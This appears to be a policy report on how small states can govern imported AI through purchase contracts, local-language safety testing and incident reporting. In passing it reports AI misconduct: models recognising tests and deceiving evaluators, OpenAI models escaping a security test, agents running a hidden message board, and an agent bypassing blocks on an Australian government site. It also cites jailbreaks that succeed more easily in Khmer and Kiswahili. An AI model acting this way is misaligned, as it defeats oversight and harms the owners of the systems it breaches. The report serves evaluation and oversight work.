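The ministry's supplier is a local firm that rents its model from a foreign developer, so it can promise only what it controls or what the developer has promised it. A tender should therefore require bidders to attach the developer's terms and state which of the five clauses they can honour. If the developer will not give notice of changes, the local firm can put the same 50 questions to the chatbot every night and report any change in the answers. This would catch many unannounced updates but could miss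 those that affect only unusual questions.

### Mottley's "condition of the sale"

Mia Mottley argued at Bridgetown that a buyer must be able to tell the seller "that's it. No more". Even a small state can do much of this alone. A ministry with a chatbot on its website can disconnect it without the developer's help, because the ministry controls its own website and accounts.

The clause matters more for what the ministry owes after it disconnects. If it has signed a three-year contract at $100,000 a year without a right to stop, ending the service after the first year could leave it owing $200,000, and officials who know that may hesitate to disconnect. The ministry can also hold back a tenth of each year's fee until the end of the year. If the supplier breaks a promise, the ministry then already holds $10,000 and does not have to sue to get it.

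Compensation and evidence from abroad are harder to obtain. A Barbadian court can rule against a foreign developer, but if the developer has no assets in Barbados, the winning party must persuade a court elsewhere to enforce the ruling. An arbitration clause helps because most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards, but the proceedings could cost more than the contract was worth. A developer with billions of dollars in revenue may not mind losing a $100,000 customer, which is one reason for small states to buy jointly.

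Mottley's interviewer had asked about the broader power to cut off a laboratory's models in an emergency. A condition of sale does not cover banks, schools and individuals with their own accounts at that laboratory. To cut them off, the government would need a law that let it order network operators to block the service, and some users would get around the block. Mottley also seems to think contracts are not enough. allAfrica reports that she said at the same summit that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in the concentration of power.

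#### Services that depend on the model

Stopping a chatbot can do more harm than leaving it on. Suppose, with invented figures, that it answers 10,000 questions a day, that one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the ministry's nurses can take 500 calls a day. Leaving it on exposes about ten people a day to a dangerous answer. Turning it off leaves 9,500 people without an answer, and does more harm if more than ten of them come to similar harm because of that. The balance changes if one answer in 20 is dangerous, because the chatbot would then endanger 500 people a day.

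The contract should therefore let the ministry switch off part of a service. For example, the ministry could block a chatbot from answering questions about doses but let it keep giving out clinic opening hours. The same applies to a model inside a larger product, such as a hospital's patient records system. If the hospital cannot turn off the AI without losing the records, its right to stop is of little use. The ministry also needs a fallback that staff have rehearsed, such as a telephone line, a second supplier or a printed guide.

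A foreign government could also order a cut-off. In July 2026 American lawmakers sought a government power to order companies to quickly turn off AI tools that might threaten the public, according to Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Such a power would apply directly to developers, which no Barbadian contract can do, but an American order could also stop a service in Barbados without any Barbadian official having a say. A contract should require the supplier to report such an order immediately, and the ministry could then use the fallback it had prepared for its own cut-off.

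#### Downloaded open-weight models

A supplier can cut off access to a closed model because the model runs on the supplier's computers, but no supplier can switch off other people's copies of an open-weight model. A ministry that runs its own copy can turn off the server, which gives it firmer control over its service than it would have with a closed model. But it cannot use its contract to stop a private clinic that downloaded the same model for free.

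The government has to act against whoever runs the copy. It can order the clinic to stop using the model, or prosecute a business that sells access to a dangerous version, if it can find them and has a law that applies. The minimum should therefore include a legal power of suspension, even for a state with excellent purchase contracts.

### What is in force in Kenya, ASEAN and the European Union

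Three arrangements at different levels of income show how much of today's AI governance has yet to be put into practice. ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, has members ranging from Singapore to Laos.

| | Kenya | ASEAN | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Lower-middle | Mixed | High |
| In place | Data Protection Act of 2019; Cabinet committee on AI | Guide on AI governance and ethics, voluntary | AI Act, which takes effect in stages |
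| Still on paper | AI Bill; draft AI policy | Any binding regional rule | Later stages of the Act; AI convention, ratified but not in force |
| Who can order a harmful system to stop | No dedicated AI regulator | Depends on each member's law | National authorities, under the Act |

Kenya has taken steps on AI governance but has not yet created the powers described above. *Kenya's Cabinet forms AI committee, adopts outsourcing policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that by early July 2026 the Cabinet had set up a standing committee to drive AI strategy and coordinate policy. Later that month the government opened a public consultation on a draft policy for AI and other emerging technologies (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026). But a committee for coordinating ministers is not set up to take patients' complaints, and a policy cannot compel a supplier to hand over its records.

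The bill would have supplied some of those powers. In October the Senate's technology committee rejected it because it considered the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry, according to Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*. By 4 December a committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and that legislation wait for a national policy, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*.

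The committee's objections had some merit. The bill would have classed systems in health care, education, agriculture and finance as high-risk, and Ngugi describes a Kenyan industry of small start-ups that adapt open-source tools for those same fields. Most of these start-ups would have had to carry out risk and human-rights assessments before launch, and skipping the risk assessment could have led to prison. But shelving the whole bill also means losing the register, the complaints route and the power to demand information, which would place little burden on most start-ups. A much shorter bill with those three parts and a power of suspension would avoid most of the committee's objections.

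In the meantime, Kenya still has the Data Protection Act, which Ngugi says gives some protection, including for automated decisions. Its ministries can also set purchase conditions without waiting for the Senate. ASEAN's members could do the same. For example, a ministry in Laos could copy advice from the regional guide into a contract, which would make it binding on that supplier.

### The Council of Europe's convention as a legal minimum

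The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the strongest existing candidate for a legal minimum. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The convention is a treaty that leaves each country free to choose its methods, and Article 22 allows any party to give people wider protection than the text requires, so it can serve as a floor. It covers most, but not all, of the legal minimum.

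| Minimum | What the convention requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Named body | Independent oversight with the necessary powers, expertise and resources | Little |
| Register | Documentation of systems that could significantly affect human rights | A list of the AI that government uses |
| Information and suspension | Access to that documentation for authorised bodies; states must consider whether to ban certain uses | An express power to suspend a system |
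| Redress | Accessible and effective remedies, and a way to complain to the authorities | Harms that do not violate human rights |
| Existing law | Permission to rely on general laws that apply to any technology | A check that those laws cover AI failures |

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to private companies that act for them, so it covers a firm that runs a ministry's chatbot. For other companies, each party chooses between applying the treaty's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links this treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which governments negotiated the treaty. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles to companies, while Ukraine has opted for other measures, according to the Dutch government database Overheid.nl (*Council of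 Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). A patient harmed by a private clinic's chatbot could therefore have quite different protection in two countries that had both joined the treaty.

The convention also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, and it lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. It would do little to make a host state inspect a frontier model during training.

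The convention is not yet in force. It had 21 signatories by September 2026, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Uruguay, but only the European Union had ratified it, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). Overheid.nl still listed no other ratification in late October. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states. The European Union is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. If the last of them ratified on 15 January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May.

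No African, Caribbean or Southeast Asian state has signed. Only the Council's members, the European Union and the other countries that helped negotiate the text can sign now. Costa Rica is one of those countries but had not signed as of October. Kenya and Barbados could join only by invitation after the treaty enters into force, and an invitation requires the unanimous consent of the parties. Non-members that join must also help pay for the parties' meetings.

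Either government could copy the useful articles into its own law today. Article 26, on independent oversight with adequate powers and resources, would be a good place to start. The convention encourages its parties to help other states act consistently with its terms, but commits no money to this.

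## Testing AI systems in local languages and settings

A contract can give a health ministry the right to see test results in its patients' languages, but somebody still has to judge those results and repeat some of the tests. A capacity baseline therefore has to include testing. It could easily ask too much, because people use "AI testing" for three jobs that differ enormously in difficulty:

- Testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help somebody make a biological weapon.
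- Testing whether a model's safeguards, which should make it refuse harmful requests, hold in a given language.
- Testing a finished product, such as the ministry's chatbot, in the place where people will use it.

Every state needs to be able to test finished products at home. It can share language tests with other countries, and it can rely on others almost entirely for tests of dangerous capabilities.

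### Which tests a state can take from others

| | Dangerous capabilities | Safeguards in a language | Finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Could the model help a novice attack a power grid? | Does it refuse the same requests in Kiswahili as in English? | Does the clinic's chatbot give safe advice about a baby's fever? |
| Access | The model before release, often with its safeguards off | Ordinary access to the model | The product as patients will see it |
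| People | Specialists in weapons, biology or hacking | Fluent speakers trained to judge answers | Local nurses and patients |
| Best place to do it | States that host developers | Any country with enough speakers | The state that uses the product |

Few governments could test for dangerous capabilities even if they had the money. The UN scientific panel's July 2026 report found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, according to Onmanorama (2026). Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them* reports that governments with such experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Hiring a weapons specialist would therefore not give Malawi better access.

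Malawi also has little need to repeat this testing. If a model can plan a cyberattack when tested in a London laboratory, it can do so anywhere, so one good test is enough for every government that can read the result. An importing state needs an official who follows the published results and knows whom to call about them.

A model's safeguards carry over from English to other languages less reliably than its capabilities do. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, reports that the effects of safety training can be weaker outside English, especially in languages with little digital text. A laboratory that tests only in English whether a model refuses to help with a weapon could miss a serious weakness. It needs speakers of other languages, and countries that import AI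 systems could supply them in return for fuller test results.

Language tests need fluent speakers, who can work from almost anywhere. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which Canada's institute assessed Cantonese. The exercise also covered Telugu, which tens of millions of Indians speak, although India took no part. Kenya and Tanzania could similarly share one Kiswahili test instead of paying for two.

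Sharing is harder when a language varies from place to place. Because Cantonese speakers outside Hong Kong live under different laws and customs, the Canadian team had to pick one variety and chose Hong Kong's. In Geneva, Costa Rica's science minister asked for tests that cover regional varieties of Spanish as well as Indigenous and Creole languages, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Safe, secure and trustworthy AI* session. She wanted governments to make progress on multilingual testing methods before the 2027 dialogue.

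Another objection is that there are too many languages to test. Africa has more than 2,000, and Masakhane, a research group that builds language technology for the continent, works on 50 of them, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). A reasonable minimum would cover only the languages in which the government itself offers an AI service. If the government cannot test a chatbot in a language, it should not launch it in that language.

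A state cannot import a test of a finished product in the same way, because the product includes more than the model. The local firm has added instructions and perhaps a library of medical documents, and patients may use it by voice over a bad telephone line. Two ministries that use the same model can therefore get very different results.

The UN scientific panel also favours local tests in its capacity-building brief of 22 November 2026, which is mainly about how countries can benefit from AI. Countries can use existing systems, adapt open-weight models or build their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), but every route requires data, suitable computing, skills and institutions. The panel considers data and its governance the most reusable of these, and the one that currently receives the least investment. Test questions are a good example, since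 a ministry can reuse the questions it wrote for one chatbot to check the next.

Countries that develop test sets with native speakers can see how a system performs in their own languages, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. A UN panel advises governments to test models in local languages and dialects before public services use them, according to Boechat's *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (2026).

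Many rich governments do not require this testing for the AI systems they use themselves. Boechat cites OECD figures showing that 83% of member countries have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment. Such an assessment can be done on paper without testing the system, so the share that requires a test may be even lower.

### How well safeguards hold outside English

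About 1.2 billion people rely on low-resource languages, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing global digital cooperation and AI innovation across the UN system*. The best evidence on whether safeguards protect them comes from the international network of AI safety institutes. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint test in November 2024. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes that test as a proof of concept. Larger exercises followed, and Singapore led the work on languages.

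In the exercise Vij and colleagues describe, testers gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Another model graded the answers, and people checked its grades.

On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but the result for every language was within roughly 10–15% of the English one. The gap also appeared in Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of digital text.

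Individual results differ much more than the averages do. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the attempts to trick it. The models did worse on privacy in English than in other languages. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, so a Kenyan ministry might gain more by choosing the right model than by waiting for developers to close the gap with English.

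Both models date from 2024, and developers have since released much more capable ones, so these figures are a poor guide to today's gap. But according to UNIN, the panel found in November 2026 that people can still bypass safety protections more easily in some low-resource languages. The joint exercise may also understate the problem for the smallest languages, because it covered only those for which an institute could find fluent experts.

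#### AI agents

Agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, did much worse. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud or obtain private information. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file containing a password that the agent should have left out of a public post.

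| | Chat test (Vij and colleagues) | Agent test (Seah and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Prompts or tasks per language | Up to 699 | 156 |
| Average success, better model | 85.1% | About 46% |
| Average success, other model | 73.7% | About 23% |

The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the table does not measure how much riskier agents are. The agents' scores also mix unsafe behaviour with incompetence, because an agent could fail by leaking a password, refusing an innocent request or being unable to use a tool. About 30% of innocent tasks in English failed in execution. Agents did slightly better in English overall, but only one of the two models did. The results are good evidence that agents need separate tests, but they only weakly support the claim that agents are safer in English.

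Tests should check how an agent handles data as well as whether it finishes its task. Singapore and South Korea ran 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service and found that agents could complete a task and still mishandle data (Singapore AISI, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*, 2026). A clinic testing a booking agent, for example, should check both that the appointment is in the diary and which patient details the agent passed on.

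#### Singapore's regional exercises

Singapore has also organised regional red-teaming exercises. In late 2024, 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, looked for cultural bias in four models, and more than 300 people took part online. The experts posed as ordinary users and collected 1,335 biased answers in half a day, 86.1% of them with a single question, according to the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator.

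Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the biased answers. The summary does not give the number of attempts in each language, and IMDA acknowledges that the experts' own language skills influenced the result, so the figure does not show that the models were more than twice as biased in those languages. The exercise was more useful for working out what to test, because each country's experts chose the forms of bias that mattered most there. For example, India added caste and South Korea added physical appearance.

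In a 2026 exercise, more than 80 participants from 14 countries tested whether simulated apps would reveal protected data. One participant needed more than an hour and 58 approaches to get the data out of an app in English, but got it immediately in Khmer, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). This is a single case, and the full results are not yet out, but any Cambodian ministry with a similar app would have good reason to repeat the test.

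### Mistakes that safeguard tests miss

Even perfect safeguards against harmful requests would not protect patients from a mistranslation, because most patients do not ask a chatbot for anything harmful. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example at the February 2026 launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of research organisations. When a pregnant woman's waters break, she may need care quickly, but some local languages describe this with an expression that literally means "thrown away water". An AI system could miss the emergency. Sibande was illustrating a risk and, in Digital Watch's account, did not describe a particular patient.

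Seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. In that language, machine translation has turned smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes, and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides, according to Marks & Clerk's *The United Nations first scientific report on AI*, a summary of the panel's July report. A nurse who speaks Tigrinya would notice such an error at once, but a tester in California who sees only a fluent English version might miss it.

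Even a correct translation can be harmful in some settings. At the same launch, Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, warned that a farming tool with a male voice could increase violence against women where gender inequality is high. Presumably a husband might object to a strange man's voice on his wife's phone. To find this problem, testers would have to ask women how and where they would use the tool, because reading its answers would not reveal it.

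The panel also found that AI applications for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits, according to UNIN, so none of this is a reason to keep AI out of clinics. Local testing helps ministries distinguish useful products from dangerous ones.

### A minimal national test

A small ministry could test its chatbot in a few weeks with a project manager, several nurses and two doctors. The numbers below are illustrative.

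1. **Choose the use.** "The chatbot" is too broad. "Advice on symptoms and medicines, in the language most patients speak" is specific enough to test. Before anyone sees an answer, the doctors should agree on what counts as dangerous, such as a wrong dose or a failure to send an emergency to hospital.

2. **Write the questions with native speakers.** Nurses can collect 300 questions in the words patients really use, including dialect, spelling mistakes and mixtures of languages. Doctors then note what a safe answer to each must contain. Translating an English test is a poor substitute. The Canadian team found that machine translation into Cantonese often produced Mandarin and needed heavy correction.

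3. **Run the product.** Somebody puts every question to the same app that patients will use, and records the answer, the date and the model version. Free software can automate much of this. It is worth asking some questions several times, since IMDA found that an app could protect data on one attempt and reveal it on another, in reply to the same request.

4. **Grade the answers.** Two doctors independently mark each answer as safe, unhelpful, dangerous or impossible to understand. At three minutes an answer, 300 answers take each doctor 15 hours.

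5. **Check the grading.** The doctors discuss every answer on which they disagree. If the ministry wants a model to grade future tests, it can have the model grade these 300 answers too and see how many dangerous ones it misses.

6. **Report the uncertainty.** The report should give the number of questions and failures, the margin of error and the version tested, with separate results for each language.

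Existing exams could supply some extra questions. *A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025) suggests using national exams, including Thailand's medical licensing exam, instead of American ones. National exams are cheap and local, and experts have already agreed on the answers. But a model may have been trained on past exams, and patients do not describe their symptoms the way an examiner would.

Larger tests take much more money and time. Dias reports that access to closed models can cost thousands of dollars and that preparing and running a test can take several months. IMDA also found human red teaming so demanding that it is looking for ways to automate it. A ministry can avoid some of the cost by requiring the supplier to provide free access for testing and by testing only the use it is about to pay for.

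### What 300 or 400 questions can show

Suppose the chatbot gives no dangerous answers to 300 questions. Its true failure rate could still be about 1%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

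A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of questions.

When a test finds many failures, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is now the observed failure rate. If 200 of 400 answers are unhelpful, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/400), or about 5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 45% and 55%.

| Questions | Highest likely failure rate after no failures | Margin around a result of 50% |
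|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | ±10 points |
| 300 | 1% | ±6 points |
| 400 | 0.7% | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | ±3 points |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | ±2 points |

A chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day with a 1% failure rate would give 100 dangerous answers daily, which is far too many. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a test with 300 questions would have a 74% chance of finding no failures. A small test can stop a bad product from launching, but passing one doesn't prove that a product is safe enough to run without monitoring.

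In the joint test with 156 tasks, a result of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points. Seah and colleagues note that a two-point difference amounts to about three tasks, so a small lead for English could easily be due to chance. In the joint test with 699 prompts, a result of 85% has a margin of less than 3 points, so a ten-point gap between two languages probably reflects a real difference.

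These calculations assume that the questions are a random sample of what patients ask. The ministry learns little more from twenty versions of the same malaria question than from one. Nurses will want to include rare but dangerous cases, such as bleeding in pregnancy, and should keep these in a separate set. If they mix 50 hard questions into the 300, the failure rate will no longer estimate how often the system fails ordinary patients. For the hard set, finding and fixing each failure matters more than the rate.

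The ministry has to set the pass mark, and it should do so before it sees the results. The mark cannot be derived from statistics alone, because it depends partly on what advice patients could get without the chatbot.

### Why a good result can mislead

A result applies only to the version the ministry tested, so the ministry should test again whenever it is notified of a model change. Repeating the test is much cheaper than creating it, because the questions and the notes on safe answers already exist. But the ministry should keep some of the questions secret, or the supplier could adjust the chatbot to pass them without making it safer.

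Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to Citizen Digital, the UN panel found that frontier models can recognise an evaluation and deceive the evaluators. A model that behaves well only during tests would score better than it should.

The opposite can happen too. In the joint test of agents, some agents seemed to realise that their tools were simulated and carried out a harmful task while warning against doing so in the real world. Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases in English for one model and five for the other. Those agents might have behaved better with real tools.

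This problem is probably worse for tests of dangerous capabilities than for tests that use a patient's question about a cough, because a request for help with a weapon looks much more like a test. Using real wording in the real app gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. After the launch, doctors could also grade a sample of actual conversations, with patients' consent and names removed, and compare the failure rate with the test's.

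Machine graders can also make a product look safer than it is. In the chat test, the grader's ratings differed from people's on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The two graders in the agent test did worse, with ratings that differed from people's on 15–36% and 23–41% of tasks, depending on the language. They were generally least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The graders were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin both were stricter than people.

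The machine grader commonly erred by accepting answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model suggested consulting a lawyer but also explained what the test would require. The grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but people rejected it because as a whole it seemed to encourage the test.

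A ministry that uses a machine grader therefore has to check both the answers the grader passes and those it rejects. Suppose the grader marks ten of 300 answers as dangerous. Doctors could read those ten and a random 100 of the other 290. If they find two dangerous answers among the 100, the grader has probably missed about six in all, and the chatbot's true failure rate may be about 16 in 300 rather than ten in 300.

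Human graders also make mistakes. Vij and colleagues found that graders sometimes changed their minds when they reread an answer, and most languages had only a few people to check one another's work. If two doctors disagree about a tenth of the chatbot's answers, the ministry should report that disagreement along with the score, because a difference of a few points between two products may then depend mostly on who did the grading.

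## Reporting incidents and responding to them

Even careful testing will miss some faults, so the third component of a capacity baseline is a way to learn about failures and act on them. For a state that imports its AI, much of the difficulty is getting information from a foreign company.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD's definitions are the best available common vocabulary. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss.

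| What happens | OECD term |
|---|---|
| A doctor testing a chatbot finds that it recommends too much of a malaria drug | Hazard |
| A nurse spots the wrong dose before the patient takes it | Hazard (a near miss) |
| The patient takes it and falls ill | Incident |
| The patient dies | Serious incident |
| So many patients fall ill that the country's hospitals cannot cope | Disaster |

The definitions also cover AI agents, deliberate misuse, psychological harm and financial loss. If an agent breaks into a bank's computer systems and the bank loses money, that is an incident even if nobody told the agent to do it. Each country can still decide which incidents and hazards its own rules cover.

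### What a minimal system needs

People need one telephone number and one address for reporting AI failures, with somebody on duty at all hours. A week has 168 hours, so this takes at least five people working 40 hours each. An office with three staff would have to share the night shift with the police or a computer security team.

The form should fit on one page. The OECD's framework, described in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), has 29 criteria, but only seven are mandatory. These include a description of the incident, the type and severity of harm, and the AI system's connection to it. A nurse could fill those in within ten minutes, and officials could add the model and version later. The form also needs a blank space because models can show new abilities after release and cause kinds of incident that nobody anticipated, as *Designing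 Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out.

It is harder to decide what people must report. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and applied them to ten cases. Five cases qualified for a coordinated response and two for an alert. The criteria discarded the other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Because the researchers chose both the criteria and the cases, the exercise can reveal gaps but cannot show how common they are. Four of those gaps matter for a small state:

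- Many rules wait for confirmed harm. A developer may know that thieves have copied its model and never learn what they did with it. States must report any case of smallpox to the WHO immediately, and a few AI events deserve the same treatment, such as an agent getting into a hospital's or a bank's computers without permission.
- Most rules consider one event at a time. The chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexual or otherwise non-consensual fake images an hour at its peak, and no single image would have met a high threshold. A contact point could investigate any fault that three people report within a month.
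- Thresholds can be too high for a small country. EU rules for banks treat a computer failure that affects 100,000 clients as a major one, but that would be more than a third of Barbados's population. The same rules also use a threshold of 10% of clients, which suits a country of any size.
- Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate, as banks do with fraud. A health ministry could count dangerous answers per 10,000 conversations each month and investigate if the number doubles.

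People also need protection when they report. A nurse who passed on a chatbot's wrong advice may keep quiet for fear of blame. Aviation investigators examine near misses under a no-blame principle, and a health ministry could apply the same principle by forbidding employers to punish honest reports. The contact point should keep names confidential and accept anonymous reports, although it cannot follow up on those to ask for details such as the version of the app used.

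A foreign developer's employees may be the first to know about a fault. Governments that signed the Paris Call, a November 2026 declaration on AI safety, promised secure channels for whistleblowers (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Barbados could accept a tip from an engineer in California but could not stop the engineer's employer from retaliating.

Finally, the contact point needs emergency phone numbers for the main developers and its counterparts abroad, and a written plan specifying who may suspend which systems. Staff should call the numbers twice a year to check that somebody answers.

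### Building on computer security teams

A working computer incident response team already has much of this, including a duty rota, secure channels and colleagues in other countries. Some teams already publish news about AI. In July 2026, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported to Thai readers that OpenAI's models had escaped a security test, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Many poor states have no such team, and each could set up a single team to handle both computer and AI incidents.

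But these teams look for intruders, and there may be no intruder when a chatbot recommends ten times the right dose. The chatbot may be working as its developer built it, and it may give the correct dose when an engineer repeats the question. The team would need a doctor to judge the answer and someone who speaks the patient's language. It would also need different evidence, such as the exact wording of the question, the model version and the firm's hidden instructions to the chatbot.

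An agent can do harm without setting off a security alarm. Suppose a clinic gives a booking agent a valid password and the agent emails one patient's records to another. The security software would treat this as an authorised user sending an email. The clinic's staff are more likely to notice, so they need to know that the response team wants reports of such cases.

A government can solve this fairly cheaply by extending the team's mandate to cover harm from AI systems, whether or not there has been a security breach, and giving it a list of doctors, bank supervisors and interpreters to call. People would still dial the same number, and the duty officer would decide whom to bring in.

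### Why a low count may mean poor detection

A country with few recorded AI incidents may be bad at finding them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists a June 2026 break-in at an Australian government website as number 1,707, which suggests a worldwide total of recorded incidents in the low thousands. If a single clinic chatbot answered 10,000 questions a day and one answer in 1,000 was dangerous, it would give 1,707 dangerous answers in less than six months.

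According to Perset and colleagues, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor has relied on reputable news outlets chosen by web traffic. Such outlets are unlikely to cover a mistranslated prescription in rural Eritrea. Totals by region or language therefore partly measure how much the press covers each place, and are not rates of harm.

Suppose one country has 1,000 incidents a year and 1% of them reach a database, while another has 200 and 30% reach it. The database will show 10 incidents in the first country and 60 in the second, so the safer country will look six times more dangerous. COVID-19 deaths were similarly distorted, because sub-Saharan Africa reported them far less completely than rich countries did. A death usually leaves more evidence than a chatbot's bad advice, so the reporting gap for AI incidents could be wider.

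The OECD planned to let anyone submit incidents to its monitor, which should help. In the first years of a national system, a rising count of reported incidents will probably be a good sign.

### Who has to report, and to whom

The law already requires some developers to report serious incidents, but only to authorities in Europe or the United States. None of the schemes described below gives a state like Barbados the right to receive a report.

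| Scheme | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Would Barbados hear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers | The European Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2–15 days | Only if somebody passes it on |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's emergency services office | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | Only if somebody passes it on |
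| OECD common framework | Anyone | National authorities and, later, the OECD's monitor | No deadline | If the report is public |
| Paris Call | Companies and governments | One another | No deadline | If a signatory chooses to tell it |

The AI Act separately requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report any serious incident to the authorities of the EU country where it happened. This requirement will have little effect before December 2027, because the EU has postponed its rules for such systems.

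Both laws could also miss an incident like a break-in at a Barbadian bank. Gomez and colleagues explain that the EU's definition of a serious incident mostly requires harm to have occurred. California's law sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Its only trigger that needs no confirmed harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls.

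OpenAI agents ran their own message board on a German wiki. In September 2026, after this had happened, Tyler Johnston of the watchdog the Midas Project said that American transparency laws so far "wouldn't actually cover these events", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI discussed the wiki publicly only after Reuters had reported on it, and said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Later that month OpenAI published voluntary rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. These disclosures went beyond what the law required, but OpenAI still decides what to publish.

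The Paris Call comes closest to a system of shared alerts. Its signatories call rapid alert systems essential, but they only "recognize the value" of better arrangements for sharing reports of serious incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Government.nl lists nine states and nine companies as the first signatories. Among them, Sierra Leone was the only African state, and Barbados was absent. By the Bridgetown summit two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

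Countries could agree to share incident reports without agreeing on how to regulate AI. Singapore's Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, has argued for this, with communication channels that stay open "even when competition is intense", according to *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026). The Future Society, a research organisation, goes further, proposing a distributed international system through which governments and frontier companies would detect and respond to incidents together.

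A simpler first step would be to require the AI Office and California to forward any report of harm in another country to that country's contact point within a day of receiving it. They would already have the report, so forwarding it would take little work, though they might need to remove commercial secrets. The rule would not cover incidents below the reporting thresholds, and it would work only if the other country had a contact point.

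### An AI agent breaks into a bank in Barbados

By the time Mottley agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, a similar incident had already occurred in Australia. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when a government statistics website blocked it. The agent got around the blocks, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database. As far as officials know, it did not reach any personal Medicare data.

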